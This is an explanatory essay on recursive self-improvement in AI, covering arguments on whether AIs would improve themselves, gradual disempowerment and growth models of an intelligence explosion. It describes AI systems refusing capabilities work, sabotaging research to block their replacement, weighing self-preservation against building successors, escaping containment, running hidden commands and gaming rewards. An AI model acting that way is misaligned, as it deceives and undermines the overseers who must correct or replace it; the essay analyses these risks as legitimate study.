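He explains this with an AI that makes paper clips. Its makers reward it for each clip, and it learns to value bending metal, because that is how it earned the reward. It then trains a stronger successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting instead. The makers get more clips, but the first AI cares about bending, so it has created a rival that will use up its metal and may destroy it. The AI could make exact copies of itself instead, but if each copy values only the bending it does itself, the copies will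 also compete.

Salib argues that an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align a successor. Aligning a successor means giving it the AI's own aims.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger, in Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
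| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AI systems to recognize the risk first, then learn to improve themselves, and solve alignment last, because he thinks each is harder than the one before. Most people can understand the risk (he cites *Terminator 2* as a popular explanation), a small number can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, an AI would not need to wait to improve itself, but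 people would probably solve alignment soon too.

So far, AI systems have little say in whether they are improved. Companies order the improvements, and the agent that repaired Anthropic's training jobs did not decide whether there should be another Claude. Salib concedes that people could push AI past the human level themselves. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim argues that a model that does such work is building its replacement rather than improving itself, and that its company will discard it for that replacement. But he also concedes that if a model refuses, the company can try again until one complies, or punish the refusal.

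The argument also weakens if an AI can check what it builds. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems might begin with a successor that is only slightly more capable and that they can still trust. An AI could also prefer changes that seem unlikely to affect its aims, such as faster chips. Salib replies that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a large gain in speed could change what the system values. A thousandfold gain may do that, but a modest one seems less likely to.

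An AI that could not check its successor's aims might still gamble. Let w₁ be its chance of reaching its goal as it is, w₂ the chance that a successor would reach its own goal, and q the chance that the two goals are the same. If the AI cares only about its goal, and the successor helps only when their goals match, building the successor pays when

q · w₂ > w₁

If w₁ is 40 per cent and w₂ is 60 per cent, q must be above two-thirds. But if the AI expects its makers to replace it next month and puts w₁ at 3 per cent, any q above 5 per cent is enough. Salib's argument works best for an AI that is already secure, so it is weaker for a model whose company is training the next version.

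A comment on Manheim's post describes a tabletop exercise in which all the AI systems were misaligned and "basically refused" to start an intelligence explosion, because they did not think they could control the result. This suggests that Salib's reasoning comes naturally to people who play such games, but it is weak evidence of how an AI system would behave.

Even if AI systems refused to improve themselves, that might not be reassuring. Salib suggests that they could work together to stop people from building stronger ones, by corrupting data, adding bugs and damaging hardware. He presents this as a way AI might save humanity from itself. But an AI that wanted to prevent its own replacement permanently would have to block such research everywhere and stop people from switching it off in response. That comes close to a takeover, and the AI would not have needed to improve itself first.

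### Richard Socher's three reasons

Richard Socher has a financial stake in this question as co-founder and chief executive of Recursive, a start-up that is trying to make AI do the work of AI researchers. The company has raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It calls recursive self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Socher, on stage in San Francisco on 7 December 2026, gave three reasons why he thinks the fear of recursive self-improvement is overblown.

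Socher said the process has physical and human limits. Self-improving AI needs compute, just as a factory in which robots build robots would still need a supply chain. It also depends on people, because Recursive's staff define the rewards and the environments in which its AI improves. The company has released Flint, a coding model with 40 billion weights, partly in the hope that seeing it will dispel some fears. Socher said people can run it on their own laptops.

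His second reason was that a company would turn off a badly misaligned AI, even after spending billions of dollars on it, because nobody would want the product. His example of misalignment was an AI told to raise a customer-satisfaction score. The quickest way is to build a million bots that call the hotline and give top ratings. If the company insists on real customers, the AI gives each caller a $1,000 gift certificate in exchange for the top rating.

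This story fits his second reason better than his first. The people in it defined the reward twice and got it wrong both times, so defining it did not give them control. They did notice the failures, as a company with unhappy customers or missing money usually would. But market pressure discourages only the failures that someone can see, and an AI that cheats without leaving a trace may sell very well. Lichtenberg points out that the argument also depends on the company being able to turn the AI off. A company cannot turn off a model like Flint once people have copies on their own machines.

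Socher's third reason was that a pause in development would mainly help whoever is already ahead. He said that other countries would not slow down until they had the lead, and that a real ban would require totalitarian surveillance. He may be right, but the technology could be very dangerous even if a pause would not work.

Jeff Clune, another co-founder of Recursive, takes the danger much more seriously. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes of "tremendous risks" and says he has lost sleep over them. He continues because he expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases, to outweigh the risks, and because he believes someone will build self-improving AI whether or not he does. He also thinks the methods behind it can make AI safer by automatically finding a model's weaknesses and helping to patch them. Socher's stake in the company is a reason to check his arguments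 carefully, but it can't be the whole explanation for his confidence, since Clune also helped found the company and doesn't share that confidence.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and reorganising work around those products are separate processes, and each takes time. Safety rules slow adoption further in places such as hospitals, where mistakes can cause serious harm.

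Narayanan and Kapoor also separate ability from power. A very capable system may control little, because people decide what it can reach. They think that an AI that took its instructions disastrously literally, like the runaway paper-clip makers in thought experiments, would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. They put more weight on ordinary protections, such as monitoring, limits on access and better computer security, than on giving a model perfect aims.

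Their account fits a hospital better than an AI laboratory. A laboratory that uses its own agents to develop its next model has no customers to persuade and no industry to reorganise, so self-improvement could move much faster than the spread of AI through the economy. People also don't always decide what a system can access. In each incident Moody recounts, agents escaped the software meant to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that such escapes are ordinary engineering failures, and that engineers know how to build better containment. It is harder to say whether they can build it fast enough, because the agents are also getting better at finding weaknesses in it.

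### Sixty years without an example

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) wrote that sixty years after Good's paper there were "exactly zero instances" of the process Good had described. He argued that experiments in self-improvement had improved slightly for one or two rounds and then levelled off, and that people, not models, had devised every major advance from 2023 to 2025. He also wrote that AI had improved smoothly as developers added compute and data, without the sudden acceleration that an explosion would produce.

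El Louadi also sees a sign of diminishing returns in the relation between spending and results. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Part of that fall is due to the exam itself, because a score approaching 100 per cent cannot keep rising by 16 points a year.

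The sixty years are weaker evidence than they sound. Evidence E favours one hypothesis over another only as far as the ratio

P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

differs from 1. Let H₁ be the view that self-improvement takes off once AI can do most AI research, and H₂ the view that it never does. For most of the period no machine could do such research, so both views predicted that nothing would happen, and the ratio is close to 1. Only the last few years, in which AI has been able to contribute, tell the two views apart. El Louadi calls for a "Bayesian update toward skepticism", and those years do support a small one, up to the time he wrote.

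A year later, his claim still stands in its strict form. Nobody has shown an AI system that improves itself without human help, round after round, with no limit in sight. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues surveyed, improvement continued for five rounds, more than El Louadi's one or two, but the gains shrank. In an experiment that Salvaggio describes, agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded their attempts. The agents could do the engineering, but they stuck with approaches that had obviously failed and did not respond to feedback. Several people quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI* also expect slow progress. Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, thinks getting there will take longer than Anthropic expects, and the entrepreneur Matthew Barnett points to shortages of data and compute.

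The looser claim that AI does nothing important to speed up its own development is no longer true. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes self-improvement as emerging "in tangible ways" at leading companies, whose systems automate more and more of their own development. Salvaggio reports that the evaluator METR estimates Anthropic's models recently made about two years' progress in one, mostly because of help from AI. People still choose the direction of development, so this is not yet what Good described.

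El Louadi also wrote that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" in an AI system. That stopped being true just over seven months later. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents organised their attack on Hugging Face, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR studied, an agent pretended to run one command while it ran another in the background.

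## The view that the danger is real but is not Skynet

Many people who worry about self-improving AI expect harm from research that moves too fast, from agents with too much access, or from the people and institutions that use AI, rather than from an AI that wants power. These harms would not be a Skynet-style takeover, but some could leave most people with just as little control.

### Faster research without an explosion

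Most of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is about the mathematics of runaway growth, but Ord begins with four reasons why self-improvement might be extremely dangerous even without such growth. He counts even research in which people still do almost all the work as recursive self-improvement. The first reason is the imbalance between AI ability and safety research, which Chan and colleagues also fear. The second is that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every later system. Third, Ord expects ability to jump further with each new release, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Finally, a leading developer would pull further ahead of a rival only a few months behind, and the winner might take everything.

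Simple arithmetic shows how the last two dangers can arise from steady growth. Suppose AI ability rises by v units a month, a company releases a model every T months, and its rival is L months behind. Then

jump between releases = vT

gap between rivals = vL

With v = 1, T = 6 and L = 3, the jump is 6 units and the gap is 3. If AI help makes research four times as fast, the jump becomes 24 and the gap 12, even though growth is still linear. The company could bring the jump back to 6 by releasing a model every six weeks, but society would then have six weeks to learn from each model instead of six months. The gap would stay at 12 unless the rival found a way to catch up, such as copying the leader's methods. Whether a gap of 12 is decisive depends on what the models are used for. It might matter little for selling chatbots but a great deal for breaking into computers.

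The corruption of successors is the closest of the four to the takeover story, because it requires a misaligned system to act deliberately. Anthropic describes an unintended version, in which the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as they build their successors. If 0.1 per cent of a model's actions were harmful and that share doubled with each generation, it would pass 10 per cent after seven generations. Testing could instead reduce the share with each generation, so the danger depends on whether testing keeps up with the new models.

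Developers' safety policies describe the risk in similar terms. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's concern that people could misuse models that speed up AI research, leading to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". A joint report by British and American government bodies also lists the rapid pace of change as a source of risk.

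Ord mentions several possible restrictions, including monthly speed limits on capability gains and enforced pauses at set levels. A speed limit lowers v, which shrinks both the jump and the gap. A pause gives everyone time to learn. But if only the leader pauses, its rivals catch up, so a leader has reason to resist one. Both measures also need an agreed way to tell how far self-improvement has gone. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, nobody has yet agreed even on the signals that should trigger closer monitoring.

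### Who gave it the password?

In the Hacker News discussion of Lunt's article, the user normalocity argued that any actor that makes its own decisions and has unlimited access will do predictable damage, whether it is a bot or a person, so "the permissions are the problem, not the actor". An old remedy in computer security is to give each user or program only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that can edit only a test copy of a program cannot delete the real one, whether it is malicious, confused or following a bad instruction.

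Another commenter, gaigalas, gave an example of how an AI could do harm without intending to. Web designers use "dark patterns", such as a close button so small that people click the advertisement by mistake, but they know how these tricks work. An AI that keeps whatever raises revenue could find a trick that nobody understands, and its owner would have little reason to investigate while the money came in. When Animats predicted that someone would soon set up such a system, gaigalas replied that recommendation algorithms had worked this way for almost a decade. But array_key_first pointed out that YouTube's algorithm does not write code to change YouTube. An agent with the same goal and permission to edit the site could do much more.

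Limiting agents' access also makes them less useful, and insane_dreamer saw no real solution except to stop users from granting permissions. normalocity accepted the point and wondered whether this was just the usual trade-off between risk and reward.

It is a familiar trade-off, but the person who gets the reward often does not bear the risk. Let b be the benefit of a permission to the user, p the chance that the agent misuses it, d the damage if it does, and s the share of that damage that falls on the user. A self-interested user grants the permission when

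b > spd

whereas people as a whole gain only when b > pd. If the permission is worth $100 and carries a 1 per cent chance of $50,000 in damage, the expected damage is $500. A user who would bear a tenth of it expects to lose only $50, and so grants the permission. The maintainer in the SOUL.md incident had not given the agent any permissions. Making users or companies pay for the damage their agents do would bring the two calculations closer together.

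What an agent is allowed to read can matter as much as what it is allowed to do. insane_dreamer thought that posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had "radicalized" the agent in that incident. Some users therefore keep broad access but add checks. The commenter visarga has a separate "judge" agent review each plan before work starts and the result afterwards, but decides the hard cases himself or herself because the judge proposes bad ideas about 20 per cent of the time.

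But human approval can become a formality. Conitzer draws a comparison with a court where an opaque AI system labels defendants "high-risk", and asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever go against the label. If experienced judges defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, engineers may find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that endorses its successor.

### A slow loss of influence

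Limits on access work only if people want to keep control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could give it away through a series of individually reasonable decisions, without any AI system breaking out or plotting against them. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work. If AI does that work, people lose the leverage of being needed, and their deliberate choices also have less influence.

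In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI decide. Even the expectation of automation could speed it up, since there is less reason to train people for jobs that may disappear.

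Governments could also come to need their citizens less. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A state funded by taxes on AI profits might behave similarly. In culture, ideas that ruin the communities that hold them have tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without human followers.

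Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows fiftyfold while the share that people direct falls from 100 per cent to 5 per cent. People then direct 2.5 times as much wealth as before (50 × 0.05), so they may feel richer, but they are relatively disempowered because they no longer decide where the economy goes. The supply of land would not grow fiftyfold, however, and people would be bidding for it with 5 per cent of the money. If AI activities also priced them out of energy and raw materials, they could become absolutely disempowered, struggling to meet basic needs in a booming economy.

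Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments tried to solve the problem by taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of important decisions and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz largely agrees with them but doubts their remedies. He argues, for instance, that if the law barred AI systems from owning assets, many people would agree to act as fronts for them.

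The process might begin while people are still doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects the AI's values more than those of the people on the team, important work could drift away from human values while still being credited to people.

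The weakest step in the economic argument is from workers losing their wages to humanity losing its wealth. If AI systems do the work and earn nothing, the income goes to their human owners. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen's response to the paper relied on this kind of human ownership. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their AI systems run autonomously because those systems will outperform supervised ones. But an owner can leave a system unsupervised and still collect its profits, so competition alone does not explain why all the owners would lose control, though it more easily explains why everyone else would.

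### People who use AI to seize power

A few owners of very capable AI could also take power on purpose. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or join an uprising. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could replace many of them and help a government stop protests before they grow. A similar check exists inside AI companies, where a researcher who objects can resign and tell the public, as Coxon did. A company whose agents did all its research would have fewer people who could object.

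Self-improvement adds to this danger by widening the leader's advantage. Making AI more obedient would not help, because the danger comes from AI that does exactly what its owner asks. Spreading the technology would reduce any single owner's power but make dangerous uses harder to monitor.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a concentration of power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe must explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual checks fail. A company with the best model would still face courts, competitors and elections. This is easier to explain for a government that already controls the police and could use AI to weaken those checks.

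Such a seizure could also make a Skynet-style takeover easier. A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI has to trust that AI, and has removed the people who might have stopped it if it proved misaligned.

### Anthropic's "When AI builds itself"

Anthropic's June 2026 essay describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. AI might do most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results, which is the future Anthropic thinks the evidence points to. Or AI might build its successors without people. Even then, Anthropic does not expect society to change as fast as AI development, because more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or "hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates".

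The essay applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the parts of a job that do not speed up. If a fraction f of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI does 90 per cent of the work a hundred times as fast, the whole job goes only about nine times as fast, because people still do the remaining tenth at their old pace. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit, because its agents now write code faster than people can review it.

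This is only partly reassuring, because the slow step is often the one that keeps the work safe. Competition gives companies a reason to remove that bottleneck by reviewing less code or letting another AI review it.

Anthropic would like the world to be able to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it, which is a more conditional position than the industry-wide pause Fortune (2026) reported it was urging. Companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever cheated could take the lead. Anthropic points to arms-control treaties as evidence that verification is possible, but says the systems behind them took decades to build. It could pause alone,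 but thinks this would mostly change which company was in front.

The offer did not satisfy David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, who complained that Anthropic warns of disaster and then chooses to "race ahead anyway", Outlook Business reported. Fortune noted that the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. Those are fair reasons to distrust Anthropic's motives, but they do not settle whether a pause could be verified. The technology site Techzine instead criticized the evidence, arguing that the essay shows hardly anything that deserves to be called self-learning.

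### What the other two camps object to

People who fear a takeover think this view assumes the hardest problem is already solved. Limits on access work while an agent is weaker than the people and software that enforce them, but a superintelligence might find a way around them or talk someone into lifting them. Bensinger and colleagues want governments to halt development, so they consider an option to pause far too little. Even Mowshowitz, who takes the slow loss of influence seriously, calls it "Phase 2", because people will face it only if they first solve alignment and avoid faster disasters.

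They could also object that Anthropic's bottlenecks, such as drug trials and elections, hold back a company that respects them but would not hold back an AI system that was seizing control. Conitzer distinguishes three levels of what successful self-improvement might produce. The lowest is a stronger version of today's AI that still works mainly through computers. The next could run factories and robots but would reason in ways people can follow. At the highest level, people could no longer understand what the AI was doing, and asking for their views would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer thinks Anthropic's remarks about elections and drugs do not describe the highest level, and perhaps not even the middle one. He does not claim to know which level to expect, and doubts that anyone has given the question much thought.

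Sceptics have the opposite complaint, that this view underrates people. They can say that if access is the problem, engineers already know how to restrict it, and that normalocity's argument about access was meant to calm fears of Skynet. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the slow-loss scenarios for showing a society in which each change reinforces the next and catastrophe approaches without serious opposition. He borrows an image from the history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. They may organise against AI, and countries may make different choices.

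Jedlička does not expect this to be peaceful. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the AI exists, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect it to weaken as states and companies come to need people less. A strike works only while the strikers' work still matters, so resistance is more likely to succeed if people object before AI can replace them.

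## Whether self-improvement would speed up or run out

Much of the disagreement about a takeover concerns how fast AI would improve itself. If each improvement makes the next one easier, people may have little time to catch mistakes. Progress slows if each makes the next one harder, which gives people the repeated chances to correct mistakes that Agar expects. Economists have long studied a similar question, because new ideas help people find further ideas, and their models now supply most of the mathematics used to study self-improving AI.

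### The growth model

Let A stand for AI ability. In the standard model, the speed at which A improves depends on its current level:

dA/dt = k · A^r

The number k sets the overall pace, and the returns exponent, r, determines whether each gain makes the next one come faster or slower. When r is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, like money at compound interest. When r is below 1, A keeps rising but the percentage falls. When r is above 1, the percentage rises and the curve reaches infinity at a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

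Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. The solution is e^t when r is 1, and otherwise

A(t) = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r))

which gives these values:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the three curves are so close that a 20 per cent error in measuring A could lead someone to confuse them. After four years, the highest is more than 160 times the lowest. A small difference in r therefore decides the outcome, and nobody knows r to within 0.2.

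The exponent comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how to adapt it to AI. Jones wrote

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

where A is the state of the technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and if it is lower they get less done, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and β above 0, the exponent on A is below 1, so growth slows. In Jones's account, technology kept growing at a steady rate only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew too.

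AI could change this, because better AI can supply the researchers. Let A measure how efficiently AI uses compute, and let C be the compute a company has for research. The amount of AI labour is then L = C · A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1 − β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, δ · C^λ is a constant that plays the part of k, and

r = 1 + λ − β

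Progress therefore speeds up when λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.7, so doubling the researchers gets 1.62 times as much done (2^0.7). If β is 0.5, doubling A also makes the next percentage gain 1.41 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by about 15 per cent and r is 1.2. If β is 0.9, the next gain is 1.87 times as hard, so the growth rate falls by about 13 per cent and r is 0.8.

This derivation treats A as efficiency, so doubling A gives a company twice as many AI researchers but does not make them cleverer. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. The economist Karthik Tadepalli objects to the assumption that numbers can replace quality. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year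 computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If numbers cannot replace quality, a company could have millions of AI researchers but none as capable as it needs.

### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to reach infinity. Real growth must depart from the curve at some point. In August 2026 he made two corrections that affect where and how that would happen.

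His first is that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. The standard model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of A. If the rate is A · log(A) instead, A eventually overtakes every exponential curve but stays finite on every date. This could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Suppose an AI system improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Someone using the standard model would predict a singularity, but none ever occurs if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points.

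The second correction matters more. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to train each system, test it and then use it to work on the next one. If every round takes six months, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so A cannot reach infinity in that time. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite.

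The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers, the researchers themselves run twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. When the first doubling takes two years, the total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. Speed then grows sixteenfold a year, which is extraordinary, but it is ordinary exponential growth with no date at which it becomes infinite.

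Whether a singularity occurs depends much less on the size of each gain than on how quickly the rounds shorten. Adding just 1 to A each round produces a singularity if the rounds shorten fast enough. If the nth round takes 1/n years, they don't, and there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A.

Several things keep the generation time from shrinking to zero. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, and experiments take time even when the researcher thinks instantly. Better chips need new designs and factories, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model underneath stays the same. Chan and colleagues mention two ways to shorten the cycle, though nobody knows how far either can go. A company can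 keep improving one model through post-training instead of starting again, and it can make training more efficient.

Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have stages. Progress would speed up while AI took over the work and shortened each round. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would settle into much faster exponential growth, and eventually it would level off. This offers little reassurance, because the dangers Ord lists do not depend on runaway growth. Solomonoff's four-year scenario and the version in which rounds can't get shorter than three months would look identical for the first 45 months.

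### Whether more researchers help without more chips

So far C has covered only the chips that run AI researchers, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips for experiments, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

Those who think this would stop an explosion argue that every idea must eventually be tested in a large experiment. Those who disagree reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, design cleaner tests and try things on small models first. Developers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. But some improvements hardly show at small scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when a developer has a lot of training compute than when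 compute is scarce.

Economists describe this kind of dispute with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for compute. If it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other. Suppose both inputs have equal weight and compute for experiments is fixed at 1. With L researchers, research effort is

1 / (½ + ½ · 1/L) when σ = 0.5

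(½ + ½ · √L)² when σ = 2

In both cases, effort is 1 when L is 1. A thousand times as many researchers raise effort to about 2 in the first case and about 266 in the second. Effort in the first case can never pass 2, however many researchers join, so the loop cannot sustain itself. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved, and in that case human researchers could have set one off on their own.

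Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. This strong shift suggests that compute can replace employees, which fits the paper's estimate of 2.58.

The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of compute, assuming that a useful experiment has to be close to the size of the company's leading model. Each calculation became cheaper, but models grew so fast that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing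 without extra experiments. The same 27 yearly observations thus support an explosion or rule one out, depending on whether experiments must grow along with the models.

The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with final training runs taking only 10 per cent of research and development compute and experiments taking the rest. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed the same over time. If the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because a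 fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

A company could also get more research out of the same chips. If researchers could learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many experiments. A single gain of this kind would allow more research, but the number of chips would still limit it. AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments could keep raising that limit, so the dispute depends partly on whether AI develops good judgement about research.

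The stock of chips can also grow, because better AI earns money that buys more of them. The economist Tom Davidson and three co-authors found that automating software and hardware research fast enough could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks were not automated. The need to build factories, power stations and data centres slows this wider feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

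### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers who estimate the returns usually report λ/β instead of r = 1 + λ − β. This "returns ratio" is roughly the number of times AI efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. It is above 1 exactly when r is, but their values can differ. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r was 1.2 and the returns ratio is 1.4.

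Davidson produced two of the main estimates at the research group Forethought, one with Daniel Eth and the other with Tom Houlden. Ege Erdil and two colleagues studied chess programs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published theirs with the research group Epoch AI. Tadepalli sets them beside his own:

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
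| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which favours acceleration, but four of the six ranges extend well below 1. The estimates are also not fully independent, because the same few people worked on several of them and much of the underlying data overlaps.

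The estimates conflict partly because they measure different things. Some are for chess and others for language modelling. Most measure savings in the cost of training a model, but only savings in the cost of running one directly increase the number of AI researchers a company can afford. Research effort is also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

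Even people who agree on the formula can get opposite answers from it. When progress is steady, the returns ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which gives

ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

exactly on the threshold. But they also list other published estimates of efficiency growth. If research effort still triples, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency gives a ratio of 2.1, a 2.5-fold gain gives 0.83, and a 1.5-fold gain gives 0.37. The tenfold figure covers the whole process of building a model, while the two lower ones cover pretraining at large and small scale.

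All these estimates come from years in which compute grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from more chips. If so, the true ratio would be lower than estimated in an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates also leave out post-training and better harnesses, which tends to make them too low.

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's figures to work out how fast an explosion might go if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Averaged over three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

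The same calculation must break down at some point, because it implies that an infinite series of such doublings would be over after about 19 months, with the tenth taking less than two weeks. The formula assumes that researchers get the benefit of each doubling before they start the next, but a three-month training run might bring several at once. The value of λ is also strange. Crowding is supposed to keep λ at or below 1, and 1.40 means that twice as many researchers get 2.6 times as much done. If the ratio of λ to β is right but λ is really 1, then β is 0.72 and progress still accelerates, but a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

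Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test of current progress that does not assume full automation. They measure ability on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above a model from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in their productivity. That is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

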